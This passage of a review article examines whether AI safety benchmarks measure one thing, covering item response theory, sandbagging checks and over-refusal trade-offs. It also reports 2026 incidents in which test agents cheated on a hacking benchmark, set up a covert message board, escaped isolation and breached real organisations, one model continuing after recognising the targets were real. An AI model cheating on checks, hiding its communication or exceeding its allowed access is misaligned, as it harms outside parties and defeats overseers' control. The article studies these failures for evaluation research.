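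Their content test reports results for requests both with and without an attack, which Ma and colleagues' adversarial test does not. Of the 18 models tested, 15 had an attack success rate of 3% or less on direct requests, which leaves almost no room to tell them apart. Under five attack methods, the rates ranged from 0.07% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 45.33% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate rose from 4.33% on direct requests to 33.07% under attack, while GLM-4.7's fell from 3.00% to 2.40%.

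The rank correlation, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.3 between the two conditions and about −0.2 between the content test under attack and the robot test. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best result of the 18 on content under attack and the worst on robots, where it carried out 69.41% of unsafe instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash was second worst on content and second best on robots.

Results from eighteen models are firmer than results from four, but still rough. The 95% interval for the correlation of −0.2 runs from about −0.6 to 0.3, which rules out a strong positive relationship. A model can evidently be very good at refusing to write a harmful text and poor at noticing that an order to a robot would start a fire. The correlation of 0.3 is less conclusive, with an interval from about −0.2 to 0.7.

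GPT-5.2 is missing from the content table, so its place in this comparison is unknown. On robots, it carried out 9.02% of unsafe instructions, the lowest rate of all 22 models. On the test of whether an agent obeys an order to stop, it failed every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 2% of the time. Yet GPT-5.2 ranked first in every language and vision-language test by Ma and colleagues, none of which involved an agent.

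Some of the 94 dimensions are doubtful measures of safety. Tong and colleagues used GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, to measure the risk that people cannot supervise a model on hard tasks. Most models had "violation rates" between 74% and 79%. Random guessing on questions with four options would give 75% wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the older models, had a rate of 20%, far lower than any other model. A fault in the format or the marking seems more likely than a safety failure shared by nearly every model.

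Another oddity in the science results is that all 13 models tested had attack success rates between 23% and 30% when asked directly, yet differed widely under attack. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 24.77% to 1.64%, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's rose from 23.89% to 55.33%. The similar direct scores of such different models may be mostly due to the questions or the judge, although Tong and colleagues suggest that ordinary scientific questions can work like jailbreaks. The social tests are small, with about 20 cases in most categories, so a rate of 75% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53% to 89%.

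Ma and colleagues found 59% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses unsafe under attack, while Tong and colleagues found 3.53%. The two teams used different requests, attacks and judges, so neither result refutes the other. Both teams set out to replace fragmented testing with something comprehensive, but a reader still cannot combine their results, even for a single model in a single modality.

### Later batteries with agents

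Several later projects cover parts of the grid that Ma and colleagues left empty, and most use newer models. Their results also suggest that an overall score leaves out a lot of detail. *DeepSight* (2026) tested 14 models on nine kinds of severe risk, and no model came first on more than two. Its overall scores spanned only about 13 points, and GPT-4o finished slightly ahead of the much newer GPT-5.2.

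*AcademiClaw* (2026) gives agents tasks set by students. Nearly all the differences between models come from one category, which measures whether the agent stays within its assigned folder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 84.6 out of 100 in this category, GPT-5.4 scored 71.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 31.6. The gap between Sonnet and Gemini is much smaller on the overall safety score, at 88.7 to 74.9. A user worried about private files would learn more from the category score than from the overall score.

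*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) generates scenarios automatically and lets agents act in them over several turns. Of the 12 models tested, the Claude models had the lowest attack success rates, followed by GLM-5.1, an open model. Five models had rates of around 50%. The Claude models also did well in *AcademiClaw*, but Claude Haiku 4.5 came last on robots. This may be because computer tasks and physical tasks call for different skills, and differences between the Claude versions tested could also be part of the reason.

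A broad battery has to separate safe behaviour from failure to do the task, as the open models in UniSAFE showed. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, classifies every attempt as a safe success, unsafe success, safe failure or unsafe failure. Every attempt by a robot that never moves would count as a safe failure. The same four categories would work for image editing or office software.

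Judges can be checked just as directly, by repeating the evaluation with other models. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of agents' general work, used a Claude model both to play the user and to mark conversations, then repeated this with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 in those roles. Claude Opus 4.6 came first of three models every time, and its lead was no larger with the Claude judge than with the others. Ma and colleagues could have checked Qwen3Guard in a similar way at modest cost.

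*MMA-SafetyBench* (2026) covers combinations of images, actions and attackers. It tests nine models on the same 1,083 cases, which plant malicious content in web pages, computer and phone screens, documents and videos. Fixed cases make the comparison between models fair, but they prevent the attacker from adapting to any particular model. The vision-language attacks of Ma and colleagues have the same weakness.

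*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes how a developer applies one protocol to chat and to agents. The chat test gives every model the same 88 sets of English-language tasks, 16,458 items in all, and uses GPT-5.6 Terra to grade the answers. The agent test has 311 tasks in browsers, code, files and other tools. It covers harmful requests, hidden instructions and pressure that builds over several rounds, and includes harmless tasks to check whether the agent is still useful. The developer also runs both tests on two models from other developers, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for comparison.

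## Statistical studies: whether safety scores measure one thing

The empty cells of a coverage table would matter little if models that did well on one safety test did well on all of them, because a single narrow test could then replace the rest. But if scores on different tests vary independently, no other test can supply the information missing from an empty cell. The four language models in the Ma report ranked differently on different tests, but four models are too few to show whether safety scores generally vary together. Several studies have now compared dozens or hundreds of models, though almost entirely on text.

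### Item response theory

An ordinary benchmark score counts every item equally. Item response theory, a method from the design of human exams, instead estimates how much each item reveals about whoever is taking the test. It uses three quantities:

- The latent trait, *θ*, is the model's underlying tendency to give the response that the benchmark rewards, such as a refusal. Nobody can observe it directly.
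- An item's difficulty, *b*, is the level of the trait at which a model has a 50% chance of passing the item.
- An item's discrimination, *a*, is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that level.

In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model passes an item is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Suppose a cautious model has a trait of 1, a less cautious one has a trait of 0, and a harmful request has a difficulty of 0.5. If the request's discrimination is 2, the cautious model refuses it 73% of the time and the other model 27%. If the discrimination is 0.5, the rates are 56% and 44%, so a single refusal is weak evidence of which model produced it. The information a request provides is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), where *a* is its discrimination and *P* is the probability that the model refuses it. For the cautious model, this is 0.79 when the discrimination is 2 and 0.06 when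 it is 0.5, so it takes about 13 requests of the second kind to provide as much information as one of the first. A request that nearly every model refuses provides almost no information, because *P* is close to 1.

Statistical software estimates all these values together from a table of which models passed which items. Researchers can then check whether a single trait accounts for the results of several benchmarks.

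### Eight text benchmarks and at least two traits

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed 192 models on eight text benchmarks containing 5,255 items. They estimated each model's trait separately for each benchmark. For the 134 models with complete results, they then used factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of underlying factors that could explain the correlations between many scores.

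One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. Capability scores are more unified. In a factor analysis of ten capability benchmarks and 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variation.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Marking method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models |
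| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of set phrases |

The researchers named the factors themselves. The last column suggests that the groups may instead reflect how the benchmarks are marked, because no marking method appears in more than one group. AdvBench is a set of harmful requests, much like HarmBench, yet the two fall in different groups. Marking all eight benchmarks with one judge would show whether the third factor is a kind of harm or a side effect of phrase matching. Some statistical criteria also indicate two factors and others three, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues claim only that there are at least two.

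The clearest result is that two refusal benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, largely overlap. Models' traits on the two had a correlation of 0.89, so running both adds little. Both were negatively correlated with OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77), which rewards a model for answering harmless requests that look harmful. The scores therefore partly cancel out in a plain average of the three, and a suite with more refusal tests than over-refusal tests rewards a model for refusing indiscriminately. Few agent benchmarks would catch indiscriminate refusal, since Li and colleagues found that only four of their 40 combine safety and usefulness in one metric or test explicitly for over-refusal.

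Because so many items overlap, short tests can replace long ones. Three fixed tests of 25 items each ranked new models on the three factors in nearly the same order as the full benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89. Random sets of 25 items did almost as well on two of the factors (0.90 and 0.87) but much worse on truthfulness (0.67). Adaptive testing, which picks each item according to the model's previous answers, needed only about ten items to reproduce the rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports roughly hundredfold reductions in test length on some of its six benchmarks and smaller ones where the items were about equally informative. With shorter tests, testers could also cover conditions that nobody has tested. But a short test only predicts the score on the full benchmark, so it has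 the same gaps.

Item response theory can also help detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately behaves differently during a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told some models to be extremely cautious on selected HarmBench items. This produced improbable patterns, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones, and a statistical check flagged at least 80% of these runs while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary models. When the models were cautious on every item, the check flagged only 35%, but comparing the results with earlier estimates of the same models' traits caught 84%. A model trained to evade the checks might be much harder to catch than these models, which were following a simple prompt.

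The sample of 192 models is large for AI research but small for this kind of statistics. Many of the models are also closely related, and 36 come from Alibaba. None of the eight benchmarks tests images, sound or actions through tools, so the number of factors across all modalities is unknown and could well be higher.

### Tests of the same concept

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure. If two benchmarks both measure bias, for example, they should rank models in a similar order.

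Capability benchmarks mostly passed this check. Safety benchmarks often failed it, and some pairs within the refusal, bias and safety-detection groups had correlations near or below zero. A concept like bias may have several parts that vary separately, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. But a buyer who sees one bias score cannot assume that another bias test would give a similar result.

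Sharing a format, such as multiple choice or free text marked by a language model, predicted the correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did. When the researchers grouped benchmarks only by whether a language model marked the answers, sharing a concept no longer helped to predict the correlation. This makes it more plausible that marking methods also shaped the three factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found.

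Some benchmarks may measure the wrong thing. Accuracy on BBQ, the social bias test that changed the order of the models in the Ma report, was more closely related to reasoning scores than to other bias scores. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly.

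Agent benchmarks agree even less. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on three of them, using the official code for each. The median correlation between the scores was 0.22. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 on AgentHarm's harmful tasks but second from last at resisting InjecAgent's hidden instructions. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so part of the model's good score may be due to incompetence.

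The study also shows that small samples can mislead. It compared AgentHarm with one measure from R-Judge, which tests whether models recognise unsafe behaviour in records of other agents. Across seven models the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but across 18 models it was 0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

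Related tests can still agree. After adjustment for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on a test of harmful requests under jailbreak prompts, although the interval was wide (0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, AgentHarm through the model's actions and the other test through its text. For this threat model, a text test may therefore help predict whether agents will comply.

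### Safety, security and privacy

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 121 models on 46 tests in nine areas. It distinguishes safety failures in ordinary use, security failures under attack, and privacy failures, in which a model discloses sensitive information. Each model gets a score from 0 to 100 in each area. Higher is always better, so a high over-refusal score means the model rarely refuses harmless requests.

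Over-refusal scores correlated at −0.39 with jailbreak resistance and −0.22 with safety on ordinary harmful requests. Deniz and colleagues call this a "safety tax" that forces developers to choose between protection and usefulness. The tendency is real but weak, since even the stronger correlation accounts for only about 15% of the variation. GPT-5 scored 90.2 on jailbreaks and 87.9 on over-refusal, so a model can do fairly well on both. Claude 3.5 fits the trade-off better, scoring 99.3 on safety but refusing about a third of harmless requests.

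Privacy scores were nearly unrelated to scores in most other areas. Their correlations with the eight other areas averaged 0.13, ignoring sign, and six were not clearly different from zero. The exception was a moderate correlation of 0.38 with safety on ordinary requests. A jailbreak test would have been a very poor guide to privacy for Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 99.5 on jailbreaks and 48.4 on privacy, or for GPT-4o, which scored 51.4 and 91.1.

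Overall scores can also rise while privacy gets worse. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the overall score rose from 78.0 to 81.8 while the privacy score fell from 91.1 to 69.4. Privacy fell by at least two points in five of the seven model families examined, but it improved slightly from Grok 3 to Grok 4. The privacy score combines different kinds of tests, including whether a model reproduces real e-mail addresses and whether its views on privacy match people's. Mixing such tests can weaken the score's correlation with other scores, so privacy may look more independent than it is.

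A model's scores can vary widely even within a single area of safety. In a jailbreak test, the gap between a model's best and worst categories averaged 47 points, compared with 16.8 points in ordinary safety tests. Resistance to one style of attack is therefore weak evidence of resistance to another.

The choice of weights also affects which model looks best. Deniz and colleagues ranked the top 15 models under six sets of priorities, including one for healthcare and one for coding assistants. On average, switching between sets reversed the order of 27% of model pairs, and GPT-4o's rank varied by 13 places. The broad division into stronger and weaker models was more stable. All the tests use English text, so these results don't show whether images or other languages would add dimensions.

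### The same order with different levels of risk

HELM is a public collection of benchmarks run on many models under the same conditions. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute collected scores from two HELM safety leaderboards. HELM Safety averages five tests, including HarmBench and BBQ. HELM AIR uses the AIR 2024 benchmark, whose categories come from regulations and company policies. Six models, all from 2025, have scores on both leaderboards. The best possible score on each is 1.

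| Model | HELM Safety | HarmBench part of HELM Safety | HELM AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Grok-4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The two leaderboards rank the six models in the same order, except that HELM Safety ties Gemini and Llama. The rank correlation is about 0.99, and random rankings would match this closely only about once in 360 tries. Someone who only wanted to know which of the six models was safest on text could have used either leaderboard.

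Grok-4 scores 0.84 on HELM Safety and 0.40 on HELM AIR, so someone deciding whether it was safe enough would reach opposite conclusions from the two leaderboards. A company that required a score of at least 0.80 would accept all six models based on HELM Safety, but only GPT-5 and Claude based on HELM AIR. Rank correlation cannot detect this difference because it uses only the order of the scores. Compressing every score into the range between 0.8 and 1 without changing their order would leave the correlation unchanged.

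HELM Safety compresses the scores in this way. All six models score at least 0.92 on the four tests other than HarmBench, so most of the differences between the models come from HarmBench, and the other four tests raise every average towards 1. Grok-4 scores 0.40 on HarmBench, the same as its HELM AIR score. Neither its HELM Safety average nor its HELM AIR average is an estimate of how often it would cause harm in use, which depends on what people ask it to do.

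The averages also hide differences between the leaders. In the Future of Life Institute's HELM AIR table, GPT-5 scores 0.98 on system and operational risks to Claude's 0.81, but Claude scores higher on content safety, 0.88 to 0.83.

The two leaderboards also have almost the same coverage, since both use text requests and mark text answers. Their agreement is good evidence that one text-only test can predict another, but it cannot show that either would predict results with images, speech or tools. GPT-5 came first on both, yet Lee and colleagues found that attacks on it succeeded between 5.5% and 34.8% of the time, depending on the combination of text and images.

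### Safety scores and general capability

Another possibility is that the one thing safety scores measure is general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. They used 26 chat models that are now several generations old. They calculated a capability score for each model from 12 ordinary benchmarks, then measured the rank correlation between these scores and the models' scores on each safety benchmark.

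The correlation with capability was 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA. It was −0.50 for MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games, and −0.67 for a test of sycophancy, or repeating a user's opinion back to them. More capable models knew more about ethics but did not behave better. For BBQ, the correlation was 0.77 on questions with enough information to answer and −0.37 on ambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues suggested that tests of knowledge mostly track capability and tests of behaviour do not, but warned against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation.

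Later results mostly support that caution. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to other benchmarks of the same concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship with capability was negative. In *PropensityBench*, which tests whether agents choose harmful tools under pressure, the correlation between safety and a popular measure of general quality was only about 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among both the most capable and the least safe models in that test.

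Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between general knowledge and safety scores can depend on the metric and the sample. On R-Judge, scores on a general knowledge test correlated at 0.71 with a metric that credits models for recognising both safe and unsafe behaviour, but at 0.16 with one that credits them only for recognising safe behaviour. In fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information, more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse in the first group of 21 (−0.44), but the correlation was much weaker in a group of 40 (−0.16).

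Differences between languages can create a misleading correlation too. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) covers ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 model-language pairs, higher scores on a general knowledge test went with lower attack success rates (correlation −0.47). After the researchers removed each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03, so a model's knowledge score in a language barely predicted whether it would be unusually safe or unsafe in that language. The attack success rate averaged 34.5% in English and 48.3% in Spanish, though the knowledge scores were nearly equal (89.2% and 87.7%). Some of that gap may come from the test cases rather than the language, because the benchmark uses different cases for different countries.

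## Incidents and real use: what narrow tests missed

Two safety tests can rank models in the same order even if both are poor predictors of harm outside the laboratory. Checking the tests requires other evidence, such as incidents and records of what people ask models to do. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had attacked real organisations. The attacks happened during tests of hacking ability rather than customer use, so they are better evidence of how companies test models than of how released products behave.

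### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, the set of hacking problems that also appears in the Astra system card. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never intended to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

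OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet. Of the 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck on these looked for answers elsewhere. They turned an internal software service into a message board, found a way onto the internet and searched other companies' systems for solutions. The 198 unsolved problems made up 22% of the test but 93% of the problems discussed on the message board.

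According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories between 10 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected the two events the next day.

METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a separate 91-page analysis. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, and that they focused on how the agents collaborated. The account of May and June, when the behaviour first appeared, therefore comes largely from OpenAI's own investigation.

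ExploitGym's score would not have revealed any of this. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, and carried on because they expected the marking software to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check, so an agent that cheated got the same score as one that solved the problem. The test could therefore also overstate the hacking ability it was built to measure.

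### Three breaches in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and each was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, a basic hacking test. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet.

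CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were live and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noticed the signs but concluded that it was still in a simulation. The internal model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic's disclosure is unusual in giving the total number of runs as well as the number of incidents. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes a total of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The three incidents involved six of those runs, four of which affected the same organisation, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI.

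Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of including at least one breach, and a tester would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance. The real risk was uneven, since four of the six runs hit one organisation. Breaches could have been far more common among runs where the model could reach a real target.

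### Whether a wider threat model would have helped

The tests measured whether a model could carry out an attack, but the harm came from models that attacked something outside the exercise. A test of whether agents stay within their limits would have measured that behaviour more directly.

Anthropic has since built such a test, called Siren. In results quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), recent Claude models looked outside their sandbox, tried to access something there or succeeded in 21–32% of more than 1,700 scenarios, but in about 2% or less when their instructions described the sandbox and its rules. A few hundred runs are enough to detect behaviour that common. Siren's scenarios are designed to tempt the model, though, so its rates do not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

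The main rival explanation is faulty isolation. It fits Anthropic's case well, because the same behaviour in a disconnected environment would have harmed nobody. The company seems to have favoured this explanation at first. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a critic's claim that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming the misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, and later backed away from this. Misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the systems were real.

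Misconfiguration is a weaker explanation for the OpenAI incident, in which agents got past working controls by finding previously unknown flaws. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considered the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. The company's later review found that the research model had cheated and probed the surrounding software more as training went on, and that training had rewarded some of this behavior, which would encourage more of it. OpenAI found this pattern with monitoring methods it had improved after the incident, so an earlier test might have missed it.

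OpenAI also had warnings it did not act on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, three days before agents began using Hugging Face credentials they had found.

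A test with a wider threat model would have given OpenAI one more warning, but several earlier warnings had not stopped the runs. A formal result that counts towards a decision may be harder to overlook than an alert to on-call staff, though this is conjecture. The most plausible benefit is a better design for the next test, because a team that knew its model tended to probe its surroundings would have had good reason to isolate it more strictly before giving it problems it could not solve. In Anthropic's case, disconnecting the environment would have prevented the breaches whatever the tests covered.

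The incident also shows how much the system around a model matters. OpenAI later built a test of how often models compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. This is the company's own result, from a test designed with knowledge of what had happened. If the result is right, the unprotected research model's behaviour is a poor estimate of what customers would see, but that behaviour is still a risk to anyone whose systems can be reached from the laboratory's test environment.

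### What refusal rates leave out

Some new tests still concentrate on harmful requests. On 1 December 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a safety index that combines four public evaluations with its own adversarial test. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) mentions recent incidents in which models caused harmful side effects while pursuing a goal. But the index, which the company describes as a first step, measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. An agent that refused every harmful request but broke out of its sandbox to finish a harmless task could still get an excellent score.

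Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) criticises refusal rates even as a measure of how models handle conversations. Its recommendations come from the company's own experience, so it is useful for understanding how one large developer thinks about testing but less useful as independent evidence. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. This includes harm to users who mean no harm themselves but could be hurt by a bad answer, such as someone asking about the right dose of a drug.

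Refusing can be the wrong response. A model that declines every question about suicide would do well on a refusal test while leaving a person in crisis without support. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes Anthropic's view that in biology and cybersecurity, too, an appropriate response "is rarely a flat refusal". The model should help with the legitimate part of a request and withhold the details that could enable harm, but a test that only counts refusals gives no credit for this.

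Nine models refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous requests in *RefusalBench*, a test of biology requests. On harmless requests, their refusal rates ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6, according to the benchmark's own results page. A test that used only dangerous requests would miss this difference, though a biologist would find some of the models nearly useless.

Anthropic's other main criticism is of tests that use single prompts. In an example summarised by Business Standard, a user asks a series of questions about finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but together they build a romance scam aimed at vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point in the conversation.

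This avoids a weakness of *SafeMT*, whose conversations included prewritten assistant replies. But it makes comparisons between models less controlled, because the models no longer receive the same messages. Longer conversations give a model more chances to fail, so laboratories that follow Anthropic's advice would still need to agree on a length before comparing their results.

Evidence from outside Anthropic, including the *SafeMT* results, supports the general point about single prompts. In the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) found that models ranked differently when tested with both single prompts and conversations than when tested with either alone.

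### Weighting scores by what people ask

A benchmark usually gives each kind of harm a fixed share of its test items, whereas some kinds of request are far more common than others in real use. Yu and colleagues suggest combining the two:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into a category, so the result estimates the share of all queries that are harmful requests the model does not refuse. The example uses Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024. The refusal rates come from AIR 2024 and the prevalence figures from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

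| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed result | Recalculated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.00001 | 0.000011 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.00007 | 0.000069 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The last two printed values do not follow from the formula. Swapping the two prevalence figures reproduces both values, so the mistake is probably that these figures were swapped. Recalculating the values reverses the conclusion. Violence is almost ten times higher than sexual content in the printed results, but sexual content is almost six times higher than violence in the recalculated ones.

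The corrected figures support the paper's argument. For every million queries, Claude 3 Haiku would fail to refuse roughly 11 requests about self-harm, 69 involving hate, 1,500 involving violence and 9,000 involving sexual content. The benchmark's non-refusal rate is about three times as high for sexual content as for hate (15.2% and 4.9%), but the estimated number of unrefused requests is about 130 times as high. Violence is the model's weakest category on the benchmark, but not once prevalence is included.

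The calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as the benchmark's requests in the same category. That is doubtful for sexual content, where many real requests may be for fiction that a model has no reason to refuse. Claude users may also ask for different things than WildChat users.

Yu and colleagues also tested how current models respond to US teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios involving suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was still about 14 times larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the researchers assumed that far more teenagers use ChatGPT (a 59% platform share, against 3% for Claude). The burden estimate would be useful to a health authority deciding where to intervene first, but a parent choosing between the two models would care more about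 the failure rates.

### Severity and determined attackers

Prevalence doesn't measure how bad each failure is. Self-harm has the lowest result in the table, but one bad answer to a suicidal person could do more damage than thousands of crude stories. The formula also treats a refusal as a success, an assumption Anthropic rejects for people in crisis. A curt refusal would therefore produce a lower calibrated frequency than a kind reply that directed someone to a helpline.

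Yu and colleagues include severity in a separate copyright example, using GPT-4 Turbo, another old model. They multiply a benchmark failure rate of 0.6% by the share of queries that are jailbreak attempts (about 1%), the chance that a failure leads to legal action (0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of $31,591. The expected cost is about $14,000 a year. Using their high estimate for damages, $2.9 million, raises it to about $1.25 million with no change in the model's behaviour. They present this as a rough illustration, and the range shows that uncertainty about severity can easily outweigh any difference between two models' safe rates.

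An average over all queries also understates the risk from determined attackers. Suppose that one attacker sends 300 requests for weapon instructions to a service that handles a billion queries, and each request has an independent 1% chance of success. The attacker has a 95% chance of getting the instructions at least once, even though the calibrated frequency is only three in a billion. If the successful method also works for other people, later attackers will not need 300 tries.

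The formula also doesn't cover harm that nobody requested. No user asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so the prevalence of that request was zero and the calibrated frequency would be zero too. Weighting by use can improve a benchmark of harmful requests, but to weight tests of agents that overstep, testers would need to know how often real work puts an agent in a situation that could lead it to overstep.

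### Comparing scores with later harm

The most direct way to find out whether safety tests predict harm would be to compare many models' pre-release scores with the harm each model caused after release. Researchers who spoke to NPR were doubtful about how well the tests would predict harm. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. This is informed opinion, and the 2026 incidents cannot confirm it, because none of them provides a comparison between a released model's score and its later record.

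It is hard to compare models using incident records without knowing how much each model was used. Suppose model A has 20 reported incidents in 100 million conversations and model B has five in 10 million. Model A has four times as many reports but less than half the rate, 0.2 per million conversations compared with 0.5. A public list of incidents would show only the 20 and the five, not the number of conversations. Conversations may also be the wrong unit for agents, because one task can involve a single action or thousands.

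The number of reported incidents also depends on who looks for them. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure had not detected the intrusions, and Anthropic found them only when it searched its old records. A developer that searches carefully will report more incidents than one that doesn't, and could look less safe as a result.

Safeguards also make it harder to compare test results with harm in use. If developers put the strongest filters and access limits on the models that do worst in testing, those models might cause less harm than models with better scores. The tests would then seem to predict harm poorly because developers had acted on the results. A fair comparison would need to record which safeguards each released system had and when they changed.

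Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower limit on the risk in real use and adding a safety margin, as engineers do for bridges. This is sensible when a test leaves out attackers or long conversations, but it can be wrong when the test is run on an unprotected model. Given the hundredfold reduction that OpenAI reports, that model's failure rate would be far higher than the finished product's.

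Models' ability to recognise tests makes evaluation results less certain, because a model may behave better or worse when it believes it is being tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's models sometimes recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour. The usual worry is that a model will behave better when it detects a test, but Mythos 5 attacked a real organisation after concluding that it was in a simulation.

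Anthropic later tested two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates Anthropic found concerning. They took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, the result may overstate the harm they would do to a real target. But Mythos 5 had mistaken a real target for a simulated one, and a model that avoids harm only when it recognises that a target is real could cause harm by making the same mistake.

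## Existing standards and joint tests

Researchers can compare models' test scores with the harm those models later cause only if the scores mean the same thing at every laboratory. Companies, governments and researchers are working on common standards, but a standard can specify different things: the terms testers use, the hazards they test for, the test items, the procedure, the contents of the report, or the score a model needs to pass.

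By December 2026, most of these efforts had standardised only one part of testing. A few cover several languages, modalities or layers of safeguards, but usually for only one group of harms.

### Shared hazards and test items

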